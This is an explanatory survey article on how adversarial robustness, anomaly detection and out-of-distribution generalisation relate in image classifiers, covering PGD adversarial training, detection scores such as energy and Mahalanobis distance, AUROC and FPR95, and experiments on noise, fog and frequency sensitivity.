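# How adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and out-of-distribution generalisation relate in machine learning

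## The three problems and how each is measured

Adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and out-of-distribution generalisation all concern what a trained model does with inputs unlike those it learned from. Inputs from the same source, or distribution, as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). A deployed model receives both, but the usual test covers only ID inputs, because engineers train the model on one part of a data set and measure its accuracy on another part.

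The three areas developed separate benchmarks and vocabularies. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, surveyed the overlap between adversarial robustness and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, and found that most researchers still study one without considering the other.

### A hostile cat, a foggy cat and a house number

CIFAR-10 is a research dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. An image classifier trained on it outputs ten probabilities that sum to one for any picture, including pictures that differ from its training data.

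An attacker changes each colour value in a photo of a cat by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, so that a classifier labels it "truck". A person still sees the same cat. The altered photo is an adversarial example, and the limit of 8 steps is the perturbation budget, written ε. Adversarial robustness is the classifier's ability to keep labelling the photo "cat" whatever changes the attacker makes within that budget.

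An unaltered photo of a cat in fog should still be labelled "cat". Staying accurate in conditions like these is OOD generalisation. Models often fail at it because they have learned a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training without determining it. For example, if most of the cats in the training photos were on sofas, a model might rely on the sofa to identify a cat and fail to recognise cats outdoors.

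Finally, the classifier gets a photo of a house number from SVHN, a data set that researchers often use as a source of images outside CIFAR-10's classes. A house number belongs to none of the ten classes, so any class the classifier picks is wrong and the right response is to reject the picture. Anomaly detection is the task of detecting such inputs. When the detector screens inputs to a trained classifier, researchers usually call the task OOD detection.

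Karunanayake and colleagues place such inputs on two axes. The first is covariate shift, where the picture changes but its class stays the same. The adversarial cat picture is very close to the training data on this axis because the change is nearly invisible. Changes of style or of whole domain, such as from photographs to sketches, are further away, and so is fog. The second axis is semantic shift, where the picture shows a class the model never learned. Distance on this axis depends on how much the new class resembles a known one, so for this classifier a lynx would be near and a house number far. An input can also move along both axes at once, as when an attacker alters a house number so that it passes for normal.

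An input's distance from the training data is a poor guide to whether the classifier will get it wrong. The adversarial cat image is the closest of the examples to the training data, but the classifier misclassifies it because it was altered to cause that error.

| | Hostile cat | Foggy cat | House number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Adversarial robustness | OOD generalisation | Anomaly detection |
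| Shift | Covariate, tiny | Covariate, visible | Semantic |
| Who picks the input | An opponent | Nature | Usually nature |
| What counts | Worst case within the budget | Average case | Average case |
| Right response | "Cat" | "Cat" | Rejection |
| Usual measure | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on shifted data | AUROC, FPR95 |

The literature uses these terms more loosely than we do in the table. In May 2016 a Tesla on autopilot drove into a trailer in Florida, killing the driver, after its vision system mistook the trailer's white side for bright sky. Karunanayake and colleagues call the trailer a natural adversarial example, but no opponent had placed it there, so by the definitions above it was a covariate shift. Hendrycks's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), uses "adversarial distribution shift" for a collection of adversarially selected but unaltered photographs, picked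 because one family of networks fails on them.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L(\theta,x,y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Ordinary training tries to make the expected risk small:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here $p_0$ is the training distribution and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. OOD generalisation uses the same formula but replaces $p_0$ with another distribution $p^*$, such as photographs taken in fog. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda, explains that this is hard because the engineer has plenty of labelled data from $p_0$ and little or none from $p^*$. If the correct label for a given picture is the same under both distributions (the covariate-shift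 assumption), the engineer can estimate the risk under $p^*$ by weighting each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. But if the training set contains hardly any foggy pictures, those few get enormous weights and the estimate becomes useless. The paper also points out that nobody can test the assumption without labels from the new distribution, so a system that relies on it can fail silently.

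Researchers mostly measure OOD generalisation by building a shifted test set and counting correct answers. The best-known such test set is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks made with Thomas Dietterich. It applies 75 common corruptions (noise, blur, weather, digital artefacts) to the test pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the models train only on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed the list of corruptions in advance to stop researchers from picking ones that suited their methods.

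Adversarial robustness changes the formula itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the version that most later work uses, though they trace the idea to Abraham Wald's statistics of the 1930s and 1940s. The attacker may add any perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, and the model pays for the worst one:

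$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{S}=\{\delta:\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ says how to measure the size of a change. With $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single colour value, as for the hostile cat; with $p=2$ it is ordinary straight-line distance. Adversarial training is the attempt to solve

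$$\min_\theta R_{\text{rob}}(\theta),$$

a minimum over parameters with a maximum over perturbations inside it, hence "min-max".

The inner maximum is the attack, which Mądry and colleagues approximate by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the budget around the photo. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with each colour value, moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has left the budget. On CIFAR-10 they took 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, then trained the network on the perturbed picture with its correct label. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for reducing the robust risk. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD only finds an approximate worst case, but the loss still went down steadily.

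In 2017, their network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. By 2025, the best models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, exceeded 70% accuracy under a stronger set of attacks with the same perturbation limit.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model gets right under attack. An attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the measured figure is an upper estimate of the true one. It can be far too high if the attack ignores how the defence works, which is why evaluators want adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence. Robust accuracy also requires the model's answer to be correct, whereas some definitions call a model robust if its answer never changes within the perturbation budget. A network that gives the same answer for every image meets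 that definition but is useless, and Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack sometimes collapsed into doing this.

The formulas give one link between the problems. Robust risk is never below expected risk, because the attacker may change nothing. If a natural shift changes pictures only by amounts inside $\mathcal{S}$, robust risk is also an upper bound on the average loss under that shift. Fog moves dark pixels towards grey by dozens of steps, far more than a budget of 8, so the bound doesn't apply, and we need experiments to find out whether a robust network performs better in fog.

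Real attackers don't limit themselves to small perturbations. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that malware only has to get past the detector and doesn't need to look almost identical to a harmless program. Limiting the size of the perturbation makes the problem precise enough to study, but a model that is robust within that limit can still be easy to fool in other ways.

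### Scores for spotting foreign inputs

An ideal detector outputs 1 for every input from the training distribution and 0 for everything else. Nobody can check membership of a distribution directly, so working detectors compute a score $s(x)$, high for inputs that look normal, and compare it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}1\ (\text{accept}) & \text{if } s(x)\ge\tau\\ 0\ (\text{reject}) & \text{if } s(x)<\tau\end{cases}$$

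Nearly all the ingenuity goes into $s$. Many scores are post-hoc, meaning that they use an already trained classifier and require no retraining.

The simplest is the maximum softmax probability. Before it outputs probabilities, the classifier computes a raw number $z_k$ for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, and the score is the biggest of them:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

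A simple anomaly detector accepts an image if the classifier gives its top class a high probability, such as 98% for "cat", and rejects it if the top class gets only 30%. Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this baseline in 2016. Hendrycks recalls that it beat the obvious alternative of modelling the probability of the image itself, which at the time did little better than chance. The baseline's weakness is that the ten class probabilities must sum to one, with no option for "none of these", so the classifier can confidently label a house number a ship if it looks slightly more like a ship than like anything else.

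The energy score uses the same logits without normalising them:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The score is strictly the negative of the energy, so a high score still means a normal input. Suppose a cat photo gives logits of 10 for cat, 6 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes, while a house number gives 4, 0 and −6. The house number's logits are all 6 lower. Softmax ignores a shift common to all logits, so both pictures get a maximum probability of 98%, but their energy scores are 10.02 and 4.02. These numbers are invented, and the score helps only to the extent that real networks give smaller logits for out-of-distribution inputs.

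Feature-distance scores look further inside the network. A layer turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features $h(x)$, and pictures of one class tend to cluster. Karunanayake and colleagues describe a prominent version by Kimin Lee and colleagues, from 2018, which uses the Mahalanobis distance. Compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training data, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how features vary around those averages. Then score an input by its distance to the nearest class:

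$$s_{\text{dist}}(x)=\max_c\;-\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where training pictures hardly vary. The full method also adds a small, calculated perturbation to the input before measuring, repeats the procedure at every layer and combines the layers with weights from a logistic regression. The regression learns to separate normal from foreign data, so tuning it requires examples of both. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, and house numbers and two other sets as the foreign data, Lee and colleagues improved on maximum softmax probability by 5.6% in AUROC, a measure explained below. Researchers have proposed many more scores since, and the public benchmark OpenOOD tracks them.

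The other approach is to change how the classifier is trained. Hendrycks explains that outlier exposure adds a penalty that pushes the ten probabilities towards 10% each on a collection of outlier pictures. He reports that the effect extends to kinds of outliers not in the collection. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier trained with rhinos and telephones as outliers also becomes less confident about emojis and airplanes.

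All these scores are computed from the picture, so an attacker who alters the picture can change them as well as the classifier's answer. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) raises the same concern in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. It states that detectors must be adversarially robust if such a program optimises against them.

### AUROC, FPR95 and the base rate

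A detector's performance depends on its threshold, but researchers usually want to compare scores without choosing one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, allows this. It equals the probability that a random normal input scores higher than a random foreign one, so 100% is perfect separation and 50% is no better than guessing.

FPR95 fixes one threshold: the one at which the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. It is then the share of foreign inputs that the detector accepts by mistake, and lower is better. ("False positive" here means a foreign input accepted as normal, since this literature counts normal as the positive class. Readers used to medical tests will expect the reverse.)

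Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different FPR95s. If a detector scores 90% of foreign inputs below every normal input and the other 10% above every normal input, its AUROC is 90% and its FPR95 is 10%. A detector that scores 90% of normal inputs above every foreign input and the other 10% below every foreign input also has an AUROC of 90%. But to accept 95% of normal inputs, its threshold must be low enough to accept every foreign input too, so its FPR95 is 100%.

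Both measures also leave out how rare anomalies are, which may matter more than anything else in deployment. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalies. A detector with an FPR95 of 10% catches 90 of them, but it also rejects 5% of the 99,900 normal inputs, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Under 2% of its 5,085 alarms are true. With an FPR95 of zero, it would catch all 100 anomalies, but still under 2% of its alarms would be true, because it would still reject one normal input in twenty. For half the alarms to be true while catching every anomaly, the detector could raise only about 100 false alarms, so it would have to accept 99.9% of normal inputs. FPR95 doesn't measure how many anomalies it would miss at that threshold.

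Hendrycks and colleagues ask for detectors with high recall and few false alarms because people who get too many false alarms stop attending to them. Some papers also report AUPR, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) against recall (the share of actual positives found). AUPR reflects how rare anomalies are if they are counted as the positive class, but the usual convention counts them as the negative class.

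### How the problems came to be grouped

Safety researchers have divided these problems in different ways. In a paper on accidents, Amodei and colleagues wrote under "distributional shift" that a model should often perform well on unfamiliar data and should detect when it is performing badly. Their example was a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does poorly on noisy speech but remains highly confident in its mistakes. Their heading covers both out-of-distribution generalisation (the foggy cat) and anomaly detection (the house number). They put adversarial attacks (the hostile cat) under "security" in a closing list of related topics.

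Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues grouped the problems differently, putting rare events and adversaries under robustness and anomaly detection under monitoring. The adversarially altered cat photo and the foggy one therefore both fall under robustness, while detecting the house number as an anomaly falls under monitoring. They also suggested that work on rare events and work on adversaries might merge, since a system built to withstand an adversary's worst case may cope better with bad cases that arise by chance. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reasonably presents the two agendas as complementary, though neither puts all three problems under one heading.

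Putting problems under one heading is not evidence that they share a solution. Researchers have to measure whether improving one improves the others. Karunanayake and colleagues give reasons for hope, arguing that adversarial and foreign inputs may share patterns a single method could exploit, and that one defence is simpler to build, maintain and secure than two. The main reason for doubt is that withstanding change and detecting it, which Hendrycks calls the "dual problems" of his own work, place different demands on a classifier. Its output should stay the same when fog is added to a picture, but some score has to change for it to detect a house number. A network that had learned to ignore every kind of change would classify the foggy cat correctly but fail to detect the house number.

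## Random noise and worst-case changes: how errors in one imply errors in the other

Researchers who study attacks look for mistakes very close to a clean photo, while those who study corruptions look for mistakes among visibly degraded ones. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that both groups are finding parts of the same error set $E$, which contains every input the classifier gets wrong. An attacker wants to know how far a clean photo $x_0$ is from the nearest point of $E$, and a noise test measures what share of noisy copies of $x_0$ land in $E$. Both quantities depend on the shape and position of $E$, so training that changes one will usually change the other, though perhaps by very different amounts.

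### From an error rate to a distance

Gaussian noise changes each colour value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Colour values in this section run from 0 to 1, so $\sigma=0.1$ is about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary. If the noise leaves the photo's correct label unchanged, the error set is everything on the far side of that boundary, a half-space. Let $d$ be the distance from $x_0$ to the boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the photo across, and along any single direction Gaussian noise is again a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $Z$ for a standard bell-curve variable and $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that it falls below $t$. The error rate in noise is then

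$$\mu=P(\sigma Z>d)=\Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

and solving for the distance gives

$$d(x_0,E)=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear model that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at $\sigma=0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is about 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the original. The formula for this distance doesn't contain the number of dimensions $n$, but the typical length of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $n$ is 3,072 and a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original. An attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs less than a twentieth of that distance, because nearly all of the noise's length is in directions that don't bring the image closer to the boundary.

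The formula also explains why robustness to worst-case changes brings more robustness to noise than the reverse. Training against noise can halve the noise error to 0.5%, but this moves the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.26, which makes an attack barely harder. Moving the nearest error out to 0.5 would require a noise error rate of about 3 in 10 million, so it would remove practically all errors at this noise level. Even 0.5 is small compared with 1.74, the distance an attacker moves the picture by altering all 3,072 colour values by 8 steps.

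Training on noise leaves error rates much higher than these. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with $\sigma=0.15$ correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. For about 40% of test pictures, another network, trained and tested at $\sigma=0.1$, misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies of each. By the formula, each of those pictures has an error within a distance of 0.31.

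Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the asymmetry on a much larger scale in *PRBench*, using 229 networks trained on seven data sets. They found that adversarial training also reduces errors under random noise, but training on random noise does almost nothing against strong attacks. The table gives their results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, meaning each colour value changes by a random amount within the stated limit. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

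| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Noise within ±0.03: as reported / all pictures | Noise within ±0.12: as reported / all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% / 92.6% | 47.1% / 44.6% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% / 93.3% | 70.5% / 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% / 83.5% | 94.9% / 79.5% |

The reported noise scores count only pictures that the network classifies correctly without noise. This favours the adversarially trained network, which gets fewer clean pictures right. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives the second figure in each pair, roughly the share of all test pictures that the network still classifies correctly under noise. This changes the ranking in mild noise, where the ordinary network beats the adversarially trained one by nine points. Adversarial training does better in heavy noise,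 but training on Gaussian noise also helps there and loses less clean accuracy. By the same calculation, a network that Zhang and colleagues trained this way gets 79.6% of all pictures right under noise within ±0.12, and it keeps 93.3% clean accuracy. They describe robustness to noise as coming "for free" with adversarial training, which is true only for someone who has already accepted the loss of clean accuracy.

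The zeros under AutoAttack are what we would expect from the half-space formula. Uniform noise within ±0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.017. If all pictures were equally hard, the nearest errors would be about 0.034 away for the ordinary network, with its error rate of 2.4%, and about 0.041 away for the noise-trained network, with its error rate of 0.9%, a difference too small to hinder an attacker much.

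Accuracy on corrupted pictures can also fall a long way without a matching fall in adversarial robustness. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with an internal layer of adjustable width. Narrowing the layer cut accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 77.2% to 50.2%, and clean accuracy fell with it, but adversarial robustness was low at every width. This limits the result as evidence that the two kinds of robustness are independent, because adversarial robustness had little room to fall.

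### Real networks and the half-space

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula holds for them. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. PGD can miss closer errors, so the distances it finds are upper estimates, as is measured robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most pictures fell close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than predicted. Adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more than noise training did, but noise training increased the noise level a picture could tolerate more.

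They also drew flat slices through image space, each containing a clean photo, an error found by random noise and an error found by PGD. In their main examples, both errors lie in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. One slice starts from a panda photo whose noisy copies the network labels "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack free to pick any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, so the half-space approximation can be good for one wrong class and still miss the nearest error.

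More recent theory finds the same distances in untrained networks. To change a random linear classifier's answer on an input $x$, the input must move by a distance on the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt n$. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at about this distance, and that a single gradient step finds them. The proof requires a fixed number of layers and limits how much their width can grow from one to the next. The result suggests that such networks have nearby errors by default, though training could in principle move them.

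The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell proved in 1975, needs no assumption about the boundary at all. Let $x$ be a random noisy copy of $x_0$, and let $\mu$ be the probability that $x$ lies in $E$. For an error set of any shape and any $\varepsilon\ge 0$,

$$P\big[d(x,E)\le\varepsilon\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

Now let $\varepsilon^*$ be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. At $\varepsilon=\varepsilon^*$ the left side is one half, so the expression inside $\Phi$ on the right can't be above zero. For an error rate below one half, this gives

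$$\varepsilon^*\le-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

with equality when $E$ is a half-space. The right side is the linear formula again. Any classifier with a 1% error rate at $\sigma=0.1$ has an error within 0.23 of at least half its noisy pictures, however cleverly someone designed it. A flat boundary is the best a defender can do.

The theorem measures distance from the noisy picture, but attackers usually start from the clean one. Mathematically, a classifier could be right about every picture within 5.71 of the clean picture $x_0$ and wrong about every picture farther away. In 3,072 dimensions, about 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma=0.1$ would fall outside that ball. A typical noisy copy would be less than 0.2 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture would be 5.71 from one. The evidence that real classifiers don't behave this way comes from the measurements on clean pictures,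 which are only as reliable as the attacks used to make them.

Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance for noisy pictures by making 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and running a 200-step attack on each copy. All five networks they tested were close to the theoretical limit. A network at the limit can become more robust around noisy pictures only by making fewer errors in noise.

### Noise as a test of a defence

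If a defence pushes errors away from clean photos, it should usually reduce errors in noise too. Ford and colleagues used this to check several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, and random resizing and padding. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Anish Athalye and colleagues had already shown that these defences made gradients useless to standard attacks without removing the errors. A noise test before publication would have given reason to doubt the defences. The test takes little computation because it needs only random samples, whereas there is no known fast way to find the exact distance to the nearest error.

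Networks can pass the noise test and still be insecure, as with the noise-trained networks in PRBench, which had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. A real defence can also fail the test, and Ford and colleagues report this exception on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small changes, but in Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$ its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. In pepper noise, which overwrites random pixels, it scored 27.5% against the ordinary network's 81.4%.

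The digits are almost purely black and white, so a network can learn to round each pixel to one or the other. Rounding removes any change too small to cross the threshold, but heavy noise does cross it and turns black pixels white or white pixels black. A sharp threshold is very far from linear, so the half-space formula does not apply to this network. Rounding does not work in the same way for colour photographs, because the grey and coloured values in between carry information.

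### Why fog and contrast get worse

The geometry gives a clear prediction for only one corruption, Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues also tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the common corruptions benchmark. Averaged over corruptions other than Gaussian noise, an ordinary network scored 76.3%, an adversarially trained one 80.9%, and one trained on noise with $\sigma$ up to 0.1 81.2%. Training on noise with $\sigma$ up to 0.4 lowered the average to 74.7%. Adversarial training helped more than noise training with blur, but less with noise.

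Adversarial training and noise training both made the network much worse in fog and at low contrast. On the most severe contrast change, the ordinary network scored 85.7%, the adversarially trained one 55.3% and the noise-trained one 19.4%. In the heaviest fog, they scored 76.6%, 44.2% and 38.0%, respectively. Lower clean accuracy explains only a small part of these losses, which are all at least 30 points.

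Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained the pattern in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by splitting pictures into waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves make up fine texture and grain. Noise has much more of its energy in high frequencies than natural photographs do, and many kinds of blur remove or alter fine detail. Fog and contrast changes act mainly on low frequencies. Yin and colleagues proposed that noise training and adversarial training both make a network rely on low frequencies, which protects it from noise but makes it more vulnerable to fog.

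To test this, they added waves of equal total size to CIFAR-10 pictures, one at a time, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both kinds of training made the network far more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the very lowest.

A second experiment is more convincing, because it uses neither noise nor attacks in training. Yin and colleagues filtered the high frequencies out of every picture before it reached the network. Accuracy rose from an ordinary network's 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise (the grain of a dim photograph) and from 84.6% to 90.6% on defocus blur. It fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast changes. On ImageNet, they removed low frequencies instead, which improved accuracy on fog and contrast changes but reduced it on noise.

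The frequency account is less useful for deciding how to train a network. When Yin and colleagues trained on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, though it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. They suspect that a network can learn to do without fine detail but not without broad patterns of light and dark, which carry most of the information in photographs. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, later found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its data set, training method and architecture, so the CIFAR-10 pattern need not hold everywhere.

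Adversarial changes also differ from high-frequency corruptions in that their frequencies depend on the network being attacked. PGD's perturbations contain more high frequencies than natural photographs do when the network is an ordinary one, but shift towards low frequencies when it has been adversarially trained. Filtering out fine detail is therefore a poor defence, because the attacker can look for errors in what remains.

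Whether adversarial training helps with corruptions depends on how the results are averaged. In the CIFAR-10-C results of Yin and colleagues, it raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, but it gave a mean corruption error of 108, worse than the ordinary network's 100. This measure divides the error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's error rate before averaging, so added errors count for more on corruptions where the ordinary network makes few. On brightness changes, for example, the error rate rose from 5% to 13%, a ratio of 2.6.

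### Smaller budgets

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in these tests had the usual budget of 8 steps, but the best budget against an attacker need not be the best against bad weather. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) varied the budget in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. Their ordinary network scored 74.5% on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with a budget of 8 steps lowered this to 73.8%, while a budget of a single step raised it to 82.7%. With a large budget, the network loses so much clean accuracy that its accuracy on corrupted pictures falls too.

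They repeated the experiment with budgets measured as straight-line distance:

| CIFAR-10-C accuracy | No adversarial training | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 78.4% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 73.7% |

A small budget greatly improves average accuracy, but accuracy on fog and contrast drops even at 0.01, the smallest budget tried, and keeps dropping as the budget grows. The 83.4% therefore gives little assurance that a network will work well on foggy roads.

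Surprisingly, a budget of 0.1 helps even though most of the corruptions move a picture by 2 to 10. Kireev and colleagues suggest the mechanism that Ford and colleagues found for Gaussian noise, in which pushing the boundary away from the clean photo also reduces errors much farther out. They contrast this with noise training, where nearly every noisy copy lies at about the same distance from the original and nothing controls the loss closer in. When they added noise with $\sigma=0.05$ to every training picture, the network overfitted to roughly that amount, with its loss lowest just below that level and higher for pictures with less noise. Keeping half of each training batch clean, with stronger noise on the rest, raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%, more than adversarial training achieved, although Gaussian noise is itself one of the 15 corruptions.

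On larger photographs the benefit nearly disappears. Kireev and colleagues tested 100 ImageNet classes and found that adversarial training, even with the best perturbation budget they tried, raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered copies of images without an attacker, reached 52.3%. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) had reported that adversarial training could strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues attribute such losses to the use of ready-made networks whose budgets had not been tuned for corruptions, which may be right, although tuning gained them less than one percentage point.

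Comparisons on ImageNet-C also need to account for file format. Ford and colleagues tested one noise-trained network on the heaviest Gaussian noise. It reached 57% accuracy when they added the noise in memory but only 10% on the benchmark's published JPEG files, though a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

Budget size seems to matter for other shifts as well. Adversarial training can make a network less reliable when its data contain spurious features, but *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies exceptions at small budgets.

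## What adversarial training gains and loses when the data change

Fog and noise degrade a photograph but leave its contents in place, so a network that relies on sofas to identify cats can still use them. Other natural shifts change the surroundings, for example by putting the cat outdoors, and adversarial training can affect accuracy on those pictures quite differently. An attacker may also alter the shifted pictures. A network might classify pictures of outdoor cats well but fail when an attacker alters them, or it might resist attacks only on the kind of picture it saw in training.

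### Training for the worst distribution

The theoretical case for using adversarial training against natural shift comes from distributionally robust optimisation. An engineer who doesn't know the future distribution $p^*$ can choose a set of candidates and train for the worst one. If the set contains every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $p_0$, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\,p_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

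The Wasserstein distance $W_c$ is the smallest average change needed to turn the training pictures into pictures from $P$ without changing their labels, where $c(x,x')$ measures the change from $x$ to $x'$.

Searching over all distributions directly is impractical. In 2018 Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi replaced the limit $\rho$ with a price $\gamma$ on each unit of cost, which splits the problem into a separate search for each training picture:

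$$\sup_P\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]-\gamma W_c(P,p_0)\Big\}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,c(x,x')\big\}\Big].$$

The right side is almost the robust risk of Mądry and colleagues, except that the attacker is penalised for distance instead of having to stop at $\varepsilon$. Ordinary adversarial training, with its hard limit, corresponds to a set of distributions in which no picture has moved farther than $\varepsilon$, so robust risk bounds the average loss under shifts that small. Zou and Liu, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, cite a related result that good adversarial robustness implies good OOD performance if the new distribution lies inside a Wasserstein ball around the old one.

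Covering a new background can require too large a ball. Moving a cat from a sofa to a garden changes most of the pixels in the picture. If distance is measured between pixel values, turning the cat into a dog may be no larger a change. A ball big enough to include garden cats could then include dogs labelled "cat", and no classifier can do well on both those and correctly labelled dogs. The theory supports adversarial training against small shifts, but it gives no guarantee for a new background.

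Distributionally robust optimisation can use groups of examples instead of pixel distance. Zou and Liu describe GroupDRO, which minimises the worst training loss over groups that the engineer defines in advance, such as cats on sofas and cats outdoors. This targets the spurious feature directly, but someone has to identify the feature and label the groups first.

### Evidence of gains: new tasks and bird recordings

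Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, mention one benefit of adversarial training before discussing its costs. Hadi Salman and colleagues found in 2020 that features from adversarially trained ImageNet networks gave better accuracy on new tasks than features from ordinary networks, even though those adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself. In this kind of reuse, called transfer learning, an engineer keeps the features and trains on labelled examples from the new task, so the network can learn which features matter there. A network tested on outdoor cats without further training gets no such examples, so the result is weaker evidence about OOD generalisation than it might appear.

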